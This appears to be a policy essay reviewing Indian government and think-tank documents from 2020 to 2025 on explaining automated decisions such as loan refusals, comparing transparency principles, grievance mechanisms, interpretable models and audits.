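NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published four documents on responsible AI between 2020 and 2022. Over that period, it came to recognise that people like the tailor may need an explanation. It gave much less thought to how a lender should word the explanation, which language to use, or how to check whether people understood it. None of the documents requires lenders to do anything.

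### Users and affected people

The first document, NITI Aayog's *Towards Responsible #AIforAll* (2020), was a draft slide deck for an expert consultation that July. One slide covered whether users of an AI system could understand why it had made a specific decision. According to the slide, if they couldn't, people would trust and adopt AI less, auditors and developers would find their work harder, and organisations might break their sector's rules. These are mostly problems for whoever builds, sells or inspects the system. The slide didn't mention the person who can't challenge a wrong decision, although a slide on accountability mentioned difficulty in handling grievances.

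The draft was firmer about the state, which would have to explain how it made administrative decisions if it used AI in them. It pointed to LIME and SHAP, among other methods, for technical help. A short checklist included identifying an organisation's explainability goals, but not asking anyone what those goals should be.

In CIS's response, Mohandas and colleagues objected to the word "users". When the police use facial recognition, the users are police officers, but the consequences fall on the people the system identifies. The three authors agreed that the constitution requires the state to explain such decisions, but they considered explainability too weak a standard on its own because officials have so much more power than the people they deal with. They wanted AI only to assist a human decision-maker in these cases. They also wanted a moratorium, including in policing and the courts,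 where the potential harm was high and nobody could predict the effects.

They also asked for complaint systems that people could use without digital tools or skills. By that standard, a lender with a review button in its loan app would also need a phone line or an office.

The next version, NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India Part 1* (2021), changed "users" to "relevant stakeholders" and included people affected by decisions among them. CIS may have contributed to this change, but NITI Aayog consulted many people, so it's hard to tell. The paper's passage on explanation is the most helpful in the series for the tailor. It names credit scoring and loan eligibility as decisions that may need individual explanations, and says stakeholders come from diverse backgrounds and must be able to understand the explanations they get. It also argues that people who don't know the grounds for a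 decision will struggle to challenge it in court.

Unfortunately, it comes in the discussion before the paper's seven principles, and the principles are less demanding. The principle of transparency calls for records of a system's design and functioning to be open to outside scrutiny and audit "to the extent possible". A lender could satisfy that by showing its records to an auditor and telling the tailor nothing. The principle on non-discrimination calls for an affordable and accessible way to complain about an adverse decision. Together, the two principles would let the tailor complain about the refusal but would not require the lender to give a reason that the tailor could dispute.

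An appendix, a self-assessment guide, comes closer to design. Organisations are meant to use it to check whether they have talked to stakeholders about how much explanation individual decisions need. They should record the stakeholders' profiles and needs in the document they use to buy the system. This happens while the organisation is still defining the problem, about as early as Naidu wanted designers to join. Later, if explanation is crucial, the organisation should choose an explainable model, provided it is accurate enough, or write down how it will explain both the general process and individual decisions.

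The guide also tells organisations to recruit testers from diverse backgrounds, but only to test for bias. It doesn't require them to check whether the testers understand the explanations. An organisation could follow every step and still release something like the jaundice app, whose coloured marks health workers mistook for symptoms.

Part 1 also describes good service design that doesn't depend on explaining anything to the public. India's public health insurance scheme uses AI to flag suspicious claims from hospitals. The reasons for each flag go to a state anti-fraud unit to investigate. The hospital isn't paid until the unit has resolved its queries, but the patient is treated without delay. The National Health Authority, which runs the scheme, recognised that a false alarm could do great harm and designed the process to protect patients from it. A lender could have a person check doubtful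 refusals before sending them, though it can't pay out first and investigate later.

### Putting the principles into practice

Satish and Syal (2021), in *Approach Document for India*, the second part of NITI Aayog's strategy, proposed that regulation become stricter as the potential for harm rises. They suggested that the government consider making responsible practices mandatory for AI that could violate fundamental rights or is highly likely to cause harm, and that self-regulation might be enough for low-risk uses. They don't say which category small loans fall into. A loan may be only 500 rupees, but being refused it may matter a great deal to someone with no other lender, and an app can refuse thousands of people a day.

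Satish and Syal's firmest legal argument concerns courts and public authorities. The Code of Civil Procedure of 1908 requires judges to state the reasons for their findings. Under a 1976 court ruling, tribunals and administrative authorities must give "sufficiently clear and explicit reasons" for their orders. They infer that anyone who automates judicial or similar functions will probably have to provide reasons too, so the AI will have to be explainable. This argument is harder to ignore because it rests on existing law rather than ethical principles, but it doesn't cover private lenders.

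The paper also proposes public awareness campaigns, which local government and regional social organisations would help run. People affected by AI would learn about their rights, the role and limits of AI, and how to complain. The tailor wouldn't learn from a campaign why the app refused a particular loan, but campaigns could still help the borrowers who blamed themselves for refusals.

Satish and Syal cite a Google report that 90% of India's internet users prefer local languages for searching and other tasks. They conclude that India needs better translation services, language tools and datasets, but they don't apply the point to explanations. They also propose a Council for Ethics and Technology to advise ministries and regulators. It would have ten kinds of members, including experts in law, social science, the environment and national security. Designers aren't among them, although the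 council could bring in other experts when needed.

### Facial recognition at airports

In November 2022, NITI Aayog applied its principles to a real system in *Responsible AI for All*, a discussion paper released for public comment. The paper examined Digi Yatra, a voluntary scheme in which air passengers use their faces to get through airport checkpoints. It says little about explanation. It states that the model's explainability "must be considered", that somebody must work out how much transparency is necessary, and that an agency should take responsibility for publishing standards on explainability, bias and errors. The recommendation doesn't name the agency or suggest what the standards should contain.

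The advice on notice and consent is much more specific, and some of it resembles what Naidu proposed in 2018. Passengers should get clear, concise notices about their data at every stage, preferably in English and at least one local language. The scheme should share their data with businesses such as cab companies only if they opt in. The head of a family shouldn't be able to consent for a spouse or dependent parents. A similar rule would be useful for loan apps, since relatives often fill in the applications.

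All of this concerns what passengers learn before the system uses their data. For mistakes, the paper recommends only that the Digi Yatra policy state how likely errors are and what happens after one. That may be good enough at an airport. If the system fails to recognise a passenger, an officer can check their documents by hand and let them through, which helps the passenger more than knowing which part of the face didn't match. The tailor can't get the loan by showing an officer a document, so a reason would help the tailor more than the passenger.

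The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy prepared a later version, NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI for All* (2024), under a NITI Aayog research scheme. A disclaimer in the report makes the Centre completely responsible for the findings and opinions. This may be a standard clause for funded research, but it means even these modest recommendations should not be read as a government commitment.

### The 2025 principles

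In August 2025, a committee appointed by the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, proposed seven principles for AI in finance, including one called "Understandable by Design". That November, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology adopted the same seven principles for the whole economy in its national AI governance guidelines. Neither document created a duty to explain, though the principle's name suggests that explanation has moved closer to design. The committee's recommendations don't bind lenders unless the Reserve Bank turns them into rules, and the guidelines relied on existing laws and voluntary measures rather than a new AI law.

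The principle in the national guidelines calls for disclosures and explanations that intended users and regulators can understand. This brings back the problem CIS raised in 2020. The tailor uses the loan app, but the lender uses the model that scores the application, so a lender that wanted to do as little as possible could argue that its own credit staff are the intended users.

A principle of explainability also gives people less than a right would. *Reasonable Explainability for Regulating AI in Health*, a paper from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, points out that calls for explainability from bodies such as the OECD and the G20 haven't established a clear right to meaningful information about automated decisions, including their logic and likely consequences.

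### Simpler models and audits

CIS had already published a stricter proposal in June 2020, a month before NITI Aayog's first draft. Radhakrishnan and Sinha suggested four questions for deciding how much transparency a system needs:

- Does the system mainly affect people other than its primary user?
- Does it try to model or predict human behaviour?
- Is harm to people likely, or would it be severe?
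- Is there no reliable way for a person to review and correct its decisions afterwards?

A "yes" to any of these questions increases the need for transparency. The tailor's case gets at least two, because the lender uses the model while the tailor bears the consequences of its mistakes, and because the model predicts whether a person will repay. The answer to the fourth question depends on whether the lender employs a reviewer with enough information to reach an independent view.

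Radhakrishnan and Sinha recommended audits for every AI system in use. They also favoured models that are interpretable from the start. Ideally, developers would combine these with post-hoc explanations, but those who can't do both should prioritise the interpretable model, because building one makes them think about the consequences before they have a finished product. Radhakrishnan and Sinha would prohibit a black-box system if people had to act on its predictions, nobody could reliably correct the results, and there was no clear evidence that a transparent enough version was possible.

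Their example from American lending shows how a simpler model can produce reasons. US law requires lenders to give the main reasons for refusing credit, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". To make this easier, a lender can build its model with a monotonicity constraint, so that the score can move in only one direction as an input rises. More months with deposits could then never lower the tailor's score if everything else stayed the same. The lender compares each of the tailor's inputs with an ideal applicant's and reports the few that are furthest away.

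The constraint makes the reason safer to act on. If the lender says there were too few deposits, the tailor knows that making more deposits won't backfire, at least until the lender changes the model. But like SHAP, the method can't detect income that the lender missed.

The usual objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate. Radhakrishnan and Sinha accept that there is a trade-off, and so does NITI Aayog in Part 1, even though it cites an article in which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that the trade-off is often a myth, especially for structured data with meaningful inputs. Loan applications contain a lot of such data, so a lender that says it needs a black box should have to show how much accuracy it would lose without one.

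If auditors examined every system, a government might reasonably decide that lenders needn't explain individual refusals. Auditors can compare thousands of decisions and have the training to interpret them, whereas an explanation leaves a busy person to find the lender's mistake alone. Explanations can also mislead people. Radhakrishnan and Sinha themselves doubt that information is enough, because experience with data protection gives little reason to think that people use information to make rational choices.

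They don't think audits are enough either. Companies can use trade secrets to keep auditors out. Auditors who can see only a system's inputs and outputs may notice a problem but be unable to find its cause. In 2015, Amit Datta and colleagues tested Google's advertising with an automated tool. In some cases, browsing certain web pages significantly changed the ads that appeared, but Google's ad settings page showed no sign of profiling. The researchers concluded that finding the cause would take more than this kind of audit.

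More fundamentally, the lender's records may not contain evidence of a mistake. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people, and 200 of them had cash income that its software missed. An auditor who sampled 100 refusals would be likely to pick about two of these people, but probably wouldn't recognise them, because their files would look like those of people with little income. The tailor would spot the mistake at once after reading that the program found deposits in only two months. Radhakrishnan and Sinha trace transparency in law to a similar idea, that people should get the information behind a decision in a form that helps them challenge it. Those challenges would also help the auditor, who could look for the same mistake in other refusals.
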